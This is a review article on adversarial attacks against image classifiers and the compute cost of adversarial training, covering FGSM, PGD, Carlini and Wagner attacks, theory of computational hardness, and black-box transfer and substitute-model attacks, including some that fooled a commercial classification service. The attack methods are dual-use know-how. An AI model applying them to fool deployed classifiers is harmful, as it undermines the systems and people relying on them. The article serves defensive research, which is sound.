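# The compute cost of adversarial attacks and of adversarial training, 2014 to 2019

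## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and what it means for compute to be a constraint

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. From 2014 to 2019, anyone with one graphics card (GPU) and a downloaded classifier could make adversarial images. Training a classifier to withstand them took days on a small dataset and thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) on a large one. University researchers blamed this difference in compute for slow progress on defences. Whether they were right depends partly on what it means for compute to limit research.

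The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). The paper adds a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. To a person the altered photograph shows the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and their network still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

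Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to change every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Since n can be very large, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score, whereas random changes mostly cancel. They claimed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Theorists were still studying the question more than a decade later, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

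### What the attacker may do

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Most of the work from this period measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8. Some papers write the same budget as 8/255, or 0.031. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for three distance measures.

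The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still see the same thing. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", preferred a definition that doesn't require the change to be small, and acknowledged that the field had no agreed definition. A budget can also be so large that the problem stops making sense. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* when discussing an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under such a budget.

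The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the compute budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it, as anyone who has downloaded the model can. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. Black-box attacks can still succeed because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another, even one with a different training set, so an attacker can build examples on a substitute model and send them to the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that attacks using a single gradient transfer better than attacks using many.

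Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The difference is large on a dataset with many similar categories, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one dog breed for another.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the attack behind the panda:

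$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the term instead of adding it.

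All this takes one forward and one backward run of the network on one image. Together, the two runs are called a gradient pass, which is the common unit for measuring how much compute attacks and training use.

FGSM trusts a gradient computed at the original image to hold across the whole budget, and often it doesn't. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

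$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit (𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations). Mądry and colleagues trained one of their networks against 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels from its starting point, so without the projection it could exceed the budget. PGD with K steps, or PGD-K, requires K gradient passes per image.

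### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the loss on a given image, which is the same problem the attacker faces. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low over the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, the trainer takes a small batch of images, holds the weights fixed, runs PGD on each image, and then makes one ordinary weight update on the perturbed batch. Because the weights have changed, the trainer has to run new attacks for the next batch. These PGD runs account for the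 extra compute that adversarial training requires.

It isn't obvious that an update computed at the perturbed images lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that it does if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

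The other worry is that the inner problem has many local maxima, so PGD might keep stopping at poor ones. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. One PGD run each time an image came up was therefore enough for training. Scattered losses would have required many restarts per image, and so more compute.

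"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that robust classification needs a bigger network. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they learned to classify unaltered images well. A defender may therefore need extra compute both to generate attacks during training and to run them on a larger model.

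### Datasets and robust accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. ImageNet, in the version that robustness researchers use, has about 1.28 million larger images in 1,000 classes. An epoch, one full run through the training set, therefore involves about 25 times as many images on ImageNet, and each image takes more compute to process. A third dataset, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits and is small enough that compute rarely matters, except when researchers try to prove properties of networks.

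Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both qualifications are necessary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how far the number moves when only the attack changes, with ε = 8 throughout:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | White-box | 50.0% |
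| PGD-20 | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD-7, made on a separately trained robust copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| PGD-7, made on an ordinarily trained copy | Black-box | 86.0% |

A measured robust accuracy is thus an upper limit, which a better attack can only lower, sometimes almost to zero. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on one-step attacks and measured about 74% accuracy against attacks of that type at ε = 16, but accuracy fell to 1.5% under an iterative attack with the same ε. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer on an input.

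Comparing results across perturbation budgets is even worse. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported 43.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reported 42.6%, but the first figure is for ε = 2 and the second is for ε = 16, which allows eight times the change per pixel. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, found that going from ε = 2 to ε = 4 with the same training method cut robust accuracy from 43.4% to 30.2%. Under the same iterative attack, the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' model was 29.1% at ε = 2 and 1.5% at ε = 16.

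The type of attack, however, made Shafahi and colleagues' test harder. They used untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against than the targeted attacks, with randomly drawn target classes, that Xie and colleagues used. Neither figure can be converted into the other, and any claim that a low-compute method "matched" a high-compute one on ImageNet needs checking for both differences.

### From 2013 to January 2020

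Researchers had already fooled spam filters and other simple classifiers, but the work that led to adversarial training began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was slow for this purpose. At the end of 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM and trained on the resulting examples, which cut one digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet, and Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, then a leading defence. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard inner attack in 2017. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a series of other defences were broken during 2018, several of them just after a major conference had accepted them. At the end of 2018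 Xie and colleagues got strong ImageNet results from PGD training on 128 GPUs. Two later methods needed less compute. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues found a way to get the attack's gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, and in January 2020 Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM and made training on it work by starting the attack from a random point.

### Three ways in which compute can hold research back

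Compute asymmetry here means the ratio of the compute needed to train a robust model to the compute needed to attack a trained one. The ratio was enormous, but that alone does not show that compute held anyone back, since ordinary training also takes vastly more compute than running the finished network on one photograph. Whether compute was a constraint depends on what researchers could not do for lack of it, and discussions of this often conflate three different complaints.

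Compute is a constraint in the strongest sense when an experiment cannot be run at all, which can be called a feasibility constraint. Wong and colleagues ran into one when they tried to compute the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks. The calculation finished at a perturbation budget of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), but at 0.3 the optimisation problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. It is far from clear that a richer laboratory would have done better.

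An iteration constraint is milder. The experiment runs, but so slowly that a researcher can try only a few ideas. Wong and colleagues were partly describing this when they wrote that the compute required by defences had "slowed progress", because researchers could not train models quickly while experimenting. Early in the field's history, Goodfellow and colleagues said much the same of L-BFGS, which had made it hard to experiment extensively with adversarial training. They responded by developing an attack that needed less compute, rather than by using a larger machine. Iteration constraints are also the hardest to document, because researchers don't publish papers about ideas they had no time to try.

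The last constraint is scale, where a group can run the experiment but not at the size of the best published result. Shafahi and colleagues trained robust ImageNet models on a single workstation with four GPUs, and noted that previously only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could do such work. A group limited by scale can publish, but it can't easily check whether its idea still helps when added to the strongest existing model.

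Whether compute is a constraint depends on the hardware a laboratory has. A run that fills a cluster for two days is practically impossible for a laboratory with one workstation. But if a smaller version of the experiment would answer the same question, compute limits the scale of the laboratory's experiment without preventing it from answering the question.

Some failures fit none of the three. Kurakin and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran their ImageNet experiments on 50 machines. They tried training on iterative attacks, the approach that Mądry and colleagues would make work on smaller datasets the following year, but it took a lot of compute and produced no robustness. They suspected that much larger models might be necessary, in which case compute would have been the constraint. It is at least as likely that they were missing some detail of the method, and more machines would not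 have fixed that.

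## Counting gradient passes: what theory says about the two costs

A gradient pass takes about the same time for an attacker and a defender who run the same network on the same graphics card, so counting the passes on each side is enough to estimate the compute asymmetry. A larger network or a slower card lengthens each pass for both sides, and the ratio of their compute times stays the same.

### The K+1 multiplier

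FGSM takes one pass per image and PGD-K takes K. Ordinary training takes one pass per image in each epoch, to get the gradient for the weights. Adversarial training with PGD-K first spends K passes on building the adversarial example, then one more on the finished example to update the weights. With N training images and E epochs, the whole run takes

$$C_{\text{train}} = N \cdot E \cdot (K+1)$$

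gradient passes. An attacker who attacks M images, with S steps per attempt and R attempts from different random starting points, spends

$$C_{\text{attack}} = M \cdot S \cdot R$$

and the compute asymmetry is the first number divided by the second.

Shafahi and colleagues give the same multiplier and apply it to earlier work on ImageNet. By their count, FGSM training takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, PGD-10 training 11 times as much, and the PGD-30 training that Xie and colleagues ran 31 times as much. Wong and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of K, which leaves out the gradient pass for the weight update. The omission hardly matters at K = 30, but at K = 1 it would imply that adversarial training is no slower than ordinary training. Wong and colleagues do count two passes for their own FGSM method.

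The formula matches measurements on real hardware reasonably well. In the table below, the first three rows compare adversarial training with ordinary training, and the last three compare it with Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method, which also takes one pass per image per epoch.

| Training | Timed by | Predicted slowdown | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, CIFAR-10 | Shafahi and colleagues | 8 | 6.9 |
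| PGD-7, CIFAR-100 | Shafahi and colleagues | 8 | 6.4 |
| PGD-2, CIFAR-100 | Shafahi and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-2, ImageNet | Shafahi and colleagues | 3 | 3.5 |
| PGD-7, CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | 8 | 8.0 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | 2 | 1.9 |

The runs on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, are the most informative because they vary K on the same network. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 training 2,053 and PGD-7 training 5,157. Both increases equal about 621 minutes per attack step, so the time grows linearly with K. But an attack step took only 77% as long as an ordinary training step. This is probably partly because the trainer loads the images and updates the weights once per batch, however many attack steps it runs. An attack step can also skip the gradients for the weights, since it only needs the gradient for the pixels. On CIFAR-10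 an attack step took 85% as long as an ordinary step, which is why PGD-7 training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training (5,418 minutes against 780) rather than 8 times.

So the count can be about 20% too high or too low. This error is small compared with the ratios that follow, which differ by factors of thousands.

### Two worked examples

Wong and colleagues list 205 epochs for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training images, the run takes 50,000 × 205 × 8 = 82 million gradient passes. Ordinary training for the same number of epochs would take about 10 million.

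Attacking one image with PGD-20 takes 20 passes, and adversarial training takes about 4.1 million times as many. Most of this ratio is unrelated to robustness, since ordinary training already takes about 500,000 times as many passes as the attack. Adversarial training takes eight times as many passes as ordinary training.

The ratio falls quickly as the attacker uses more passes. PGD-20 on all 10,000 test images takes 200,000 passes, and the training run takes only 410 times as many. Wong and colleagues evaluated their models with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, or 500 passes per image. On the full test set that comes to 5 million passes, which lowers the ratio to 16.

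Some attacks take even more steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. At 10,000 steps per image, an attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 100 million passes, more than the 82 million used to train the model.

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The organisers never released the test set labels, so researchers report results on the validation images. A 110-epoch PGD-30 training run takes 1,281,167 × 110 × 31, or about 4.4 billion, passes. A very thorough attack, with 2,000 steps on each validation image, takes 100 million passes.

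| Dataset | What the attacker does | Attack passes | Training passes per attack pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM on one image | 1 | 82 million |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 on one image | 20 | 4.1 million |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 on 10,000 images | 200,000 | 410 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 steps, 10 restarts, on 10,000 images | 5 million | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 steps on one image | 2,000 | 2.2 million |
| ImageNet | 10,000 steps on 1,000 images | 10 million | 440 |
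| ImageNet | 2,000 steps on 50,000 images | 100 million | 44 |

The second ImageNet row combines the number of images that Athalye and colleagues attacked on that dataset, 1,000, with the upper end of their range of steps.

The relevant row depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone who wants to get one photograph past a classifier needs to attack only a single image, so the ratio of training compute to attack compute is in the millions. A researcher who wants to show that a published defence fails needs a convincing sample of test images, which brings the ratio down to the tens or hundreds. The defender has to run the same kind of evaluation before publishing, and so also uses much of the compute that seems to be needed only by the attacker. On CIFAR-10, though, even the 500-pass evaluation adds only about 6% to the training compute.

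### The defender pays once and the attacker pays per image

The defender trains the model once, however many people use it afterwards, while the attacker has to run new passes for every image. An attacker using 20 passes per image would have to attack 4.1 million CIFAR-10 images to match the defender's 82 million passes, or 164,000 images at 500 passes each. For a company that runs a classifier on billions of uploads, that one-off training isn't much of a burden, so the ratio for a single image overstates the defender's difficulty.

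Unlike the company, a researcher testing new defences has to train a model for each idea, and usually several to find settings that work. If ten ideas need five runs each, the 82 million passes become 4.1 billion, about as many as the ImageNet run above. An attack researcher with ten ideas can try all of them on the same downloaded model. For defence researchers, who face the iteration constraint, the multiplier of eight matters more than the ratio of millions because it determines how many ideas a group can test with a fixed number of GPU-hours. Later methods that avoid the multiplier therefore helped researchers more than the unchanged compute needed for attacks might suggest.

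A black-box attacker who relies on transfer may also have to train a substitute model once, before attacking. An ordinary CIFAR-10 substitute takes about 10 million passes to train, but attacks made on one barely affected the robust model of Mądry and colleagues. Attacks made on a robust copy did much more damage, but training that copy takes the same 82 million passes that the defender used. The difference in compute between attacker and defender therefore depends heavily on the attacker having the weights.

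An attacker without the weights can also send queries to the target. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) derives lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs. For one learning task and a simple class of networks, quadratic neural networks, the bound grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Such limits can protect a model behind a paid interface, but not a model that attackers can download and run as often as they like.

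### Attack time as a measure of how broken a model is

Few researchers have put the two costs side by side. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, remark that the relative costs of attacks and defences "are rarely discussed". They contrast training times of hours or days with attacks that succeed in seconds. They borrow the idea of a survival time from medicine and industrial quality control, where it is the time until a patient dies or a part fails. Here it is the time until an attack makes the model misclassify an image. Their score is

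$$\bar{C}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

where t_train is the total training time divided by the number of training images, and 𝔼[T] is the expected survival time under attacks within the budget. They call a model broken if the score is well above 1, because attacking it is then cheaper than training it.

To estimate survival times, they trained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with between 18 and 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran six kinds of attack on 100 images at a time, using one V100 GPU, and fitted statistical models to the times. Every configuration did very badly against PGD and the fast gradient method. Deeper networks survived somewhat longer, but mainly because they take longer to run, which also slows the attacker. The gain was small compared with the extra training time, and the smallest network tended to have the best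 score.

These results cover only defences that need little compute, such as adding noise to the training images or withholding a prediction when the model's confidence is low. Meyers and colleagues left out adversarial training because it takes too long to run, so they didn't measure the case in which the defender's compute matters most.

The score would probably also have treated adversarial training unfairly, as a rough version in gradient passes shows. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model takes 205 passes per training image, and PGD-20 fools it nearly every time with 20 passes, which gives a score of about 10. The PGD-7 model takes 1,640 passes per training image. PGD-20 fools it on 54% of test images, so each success takes about 37 passes, and the score is about 44. The score therefore rates the PGD-7 model as about four times as broken as the ordinary one, even though it resists almost half of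 the attacks and the ordinary model resists almost none.

Meyers and colleagues accept this implication, arguing that methods which greatly increase training time may work against the model builder. But their score weighs the defender's one-off training compute against a single successful attack. That makes sense if one failure would be a disaster. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a defence is worth its compute, which should depend on how many images the model will process and how much harm each error does.

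### An attacker needs one success

Attackers and defenders also differ in what they have to show. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker has to demonstrate only one way to bypass a defence, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed. This asymmetry is easy to confuse with the one in compute, but it would exist even if training took no compute.

A defender cannot check every allowed perturbation of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and at ε = 8 each value can take up to 17 whole-number levels. One image therefore has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed perturbations, a number with about 3,780 digits. The defender can try a tiny sample of these with an attack, or look for a mathematical proof that covers them all. Certified defences attempt such a proof, but it is also hard to compute exactly.

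Running the same attack for longer does not prove that a model is robust. Shafahi and colleagues tested the PGD-7 model of Mądry and colleagues with attacks of increasing strength. Its accuracy was 45.84% under PGD-20, 45.29% under PGD-100, and 45.53% under PGD-20 with 10 restarts. Five times the compute therefore lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, and ten times lowered it by 0.31. Such small drops seem to reflect real robustness in this model, but they can also occur when a defence gives the attack useless gradients, so that additional steps achieve nothing. In such cases, Athalye and colleagues needed a different way of computing the gradient, which depended on understanding the defence.

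So the logical asymmetry mainly requires the defender to be ingenious and honest in looking for attacks. More compute helps a little, because it lets a group run more kinds of attack, but a single GPU is enough for most of them at CIFAR-10 scale.

### Could robust learning be computationally hard?

The count so far assumes that PGD training does produce a robust model if the trainer pays for it. A group of theorists suggested a more pessimistic possibility, that for some problems no affordable amount of computation is enough. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four explanations for why all known classifiers were vulnerable:

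1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data suffice, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the second explanation, a question that belongs to the theory of sample complexity, and show that the third is possible.

Their proof concerns algorithms in the statistical query model. A learner in this model submits a function of the input and the label, and gets back the average of that function over the whole distribution, with a small error. It never sees individual examples. The model still covers most of the standard methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, because a gradient is an average over examples. It also covers adversarial training, where the trainer computes something for each image separately and averages the results.

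The hard problem has two classes of points in d dimensions. In most directions, both classes are plain Gaussian noise. In a few hidden directions, the values of each class cluster around a different set of points. The two classes' clusters don't overlap, but they are spaced so that both distributions match a Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart, even after a moderate perturbation. A learner who doesn't know them has exponentially many candidate directions to consider, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them, because the average it returns would look like noise for nearly all candidates.

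So far the problem is hard even without an attacker. The last step adds a coordinate that is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. A linear classifier can then classify every example correctly from this coordinate alone. But an attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can overwrite it, which leaves the classifier with the hard problem. Learning to classify is therefore easy, while learning to classify robustly takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of d.

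The theorem covers only statistical query algorithms and artificial distributions. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for any algorithm. They call a similar result for natural distributions the most important open question, and a difficult one, since nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

A follow-up later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), addressed the first weakness by replacing the hidden directions with a secret key. One class consists of random strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm of any kind can learn to tell the classes apart robustly in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

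The second weakness got worse in 2019, when *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, strengthened the hardness results but also proved a converse. Any task that has an efficient but hard-to-learn robust classifier can be turned into a one-way function, a basic building block of cryptography that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They would find it very surprising if cryptography came out of classifying natural images, so they favor the fourth explanation, that the right algorithm for natural tasks exists but is still undiscovered. They also point out that the converse applies only to a strong form of hardness, in which one efficient attack defeats every classifier that an efficient learner could produce, so images might still be hard in some weaker sense.

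These theorems have little bearing on practice on CIFAR-10, because they describe how computation grows with dimension, and CIFAR-10's dimension is fixed. Degwekar and colleagues warn that polynomial time is a coarse stand-in for efficiency. By that standard, a method counts as efficient whether it takes 8 or 8,000 times as long as ordinary training. Researchers complained about the difference between 780 and 5,418 minutes, which this standard is too coarse to capture.

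There is also direct evidence that CIFAR-10 isn't the kind of problem constructed in these proofs. In those problems, an efficient learner can't do noticeably better than guessing, even against arbitrarily small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10%, and the model of Mądry and colleagues scores about 46% at ε = 8. That figure is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, but Shafahi and colleagues cite a certified ImageNet defence with a claimed 12% accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. Some of the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy may still be computationally hard to close, but the theorems don't give much reason to believe it.

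If images did contain a problem like this, limited compute would have constrained companies almost as much as academic researchers. When the compute required doubles with each added dimension, a thousand times more compute is enough for only about ten more dimensions.

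## Measured attacks on pretrained models

Attacks on undefended classifiers succeeded almost every time from the beginning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial version of every image they tried, on a small digit network, a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, and AlexNet, then the best-known ImageNet classifier. AlexNet labelled a varied set of their altered photographs "ostrich", although the typical pixel value had moved by less than 2 levels out of 255. Later work mostly changed how much compute an attack took and whether the attacker needed the weights.

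### From many gradients to one

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that minimises

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert + L(\theta, x+r, l)$$

while every pixel of x + r stays within the valid range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network gives more probability to l. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its label. If it is too small, the image changes more than it needs to. They therefore had to search for a good value, running the L-BFGS optimiser again for each one they tried, and every run took many gradients.

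FGSM computes one gradient and then applies a perturbation of fixed size ε, without an optimiser or a search for the smallest change that works. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this was enough to raise a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87%, with ε at about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation. The network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

*ZOO* (2017), a paper on attacking models without their weights, reports attack times on one Nvidia K80 GPU. FGSM took about 0.005 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. A later optimisation attack, similar in general form to the L-BFGS attack, took about 12 seconds, or 2,400 times as long.

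### Twenty passes on ImageNet

FGSM, which computes only one gradient, is less reliable on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues reported error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM for budgets between ε = 2 and ε = 32. Their ordinary Inception v3 network already misclassified about 22% of unaltered images, so the attack added between 41 and 47 percentage points.

Their iterative least-likely-class attack did much better. It finds the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, then takes repeated small steps towards that label, changing each pixel value by 1 level per step. They reported that the network misclassified over 99% of the resulting images at a budget of 16, and fewer at smaller budgets. The table gives the accuracy of their ordinary network under three attacks. The number of steps applies to the two iterative attacks and follows their rule of using the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

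| ε | Steps | One step towards the least likely label | Repeated steps towards the least likely label | Repeated steps away from the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 20 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

A larger perturbation budget (ε) hardly helped the one-step attack. Extra steps helped, but only when they moved towards the least likely label. At ε = 16, both iterative attacks used 20 passes, but stepping away from the correct label left 25.9% of images correctly classified, while stepping towards the least likely label left 0.7%. The direction of the steps mattered more here than the number of passes, and changing it required no extra compute.

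### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to optimisation and made it much more effective. Their attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta\rVert_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where t is the target label and Z(x') are the network's raw scores for each class, before it converts them to probabilities. The function f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the target, and reaches zero when the target catches up. From then on, the optimiser has nothing to gain except by making the change smaller.

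They chose this f by testing seven candidates. The best produced changes about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had mostly used. For this comparison they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, or 200,000 gradient passes per adversarial example. They reported that 1,000 steps reached 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases, so 20,000 passes would usually have done nearly as well.

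Even so, none of their attacks took longer than "a few minutes" on any one image. They did not give exact times, because they had optimised only some of the attacks for the GPU. Running hundreds of images in parallel on one card made their ℓ2 attack 10 to 100 times faster, a larger difference in speed than that between most attack methods.

The attack succeeded on every image, for every choice of target, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But iterative attacks that took much less compute did almost as well. The next table shows targeted attacks on a downloaded Inception v3, with the average largest pixel change converted to the 0 to 255 scale. The attacks had no limit on the size of the change.

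| Attack | Random target: success | Random target: change | Least likely target: success | Least likely target: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2% | 16 | 0% | – |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99% | 2.6 | 98% | 7.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ | 100% | 1.5 | 100% | 2.6 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack was about ten times slower than the iterative attack. On an undefended model, the extra compute made the change to the image smaller but didn't make the attack succeed more often. A smaller change is of little use to an attacker who is allowed to shift every pixel by 8 or 16 levels. The attack was far more useful against defences such as defensive distillation, which had stopped the earlier attacks.

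FGSM's 2% success rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal. When any wrong label counted as success and the attacker could use the smallest ε that worked for each image, FGSM succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average change of about one level.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) required too much computation to run on ImageNet. It tries to change as few pixels as possible, and at each step it searches for the best pair of pixel values to alter. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion. They couldn't run the attack on ImageNet and recorded it as failing every time. Their own attack also tries to change as few pixels as possible, but it starts with all the pixels and uses gradients to discard the ones that matter least. It succeeded on every image.

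### Attacking without the weights

If a model is available only through a web interface, an attacker can only send an image and read the output, which may be a list of probabilities or just a label. Each image sent is a query, and the owner of the service can count queries, charge for them and refuse them. *ZOO* and the other black-box attacks in this period differ mainly in how many queries they need.

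Attackers who can't query the target model have to rely on adversarial examples transferring from another model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. In the first transfer experiments, by Szegedy and colleagues, images made to fool one digit classifier gave other classifiers error rates between 2% and 87%.

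Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large models, but that other models almost never gave targeted examples the intended label. They then attacked several models at once. An image that fools every model in a group is more likely to work because of something the models share, and so to fool another model. With this method a large proportion of targeted examples transferred, and some of the images fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. Each step takes one gradient pass per model in the group, which is little compute for an attacker who has downloaded the models, but training them first takes much more.

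### Training a substitute

An attacker who can query the target model can build a better substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumed an attacker who sees only labels and has no large dataset. The attacker collects a few images, queries the target model for their labels, and trains a small network on the results. Next, the attacker adds a copy of each image, shifted in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for that image's label, and queries the target for the copies' labels. The set doubles with every round. Substitutes trained on labelled random noise didn't learn.

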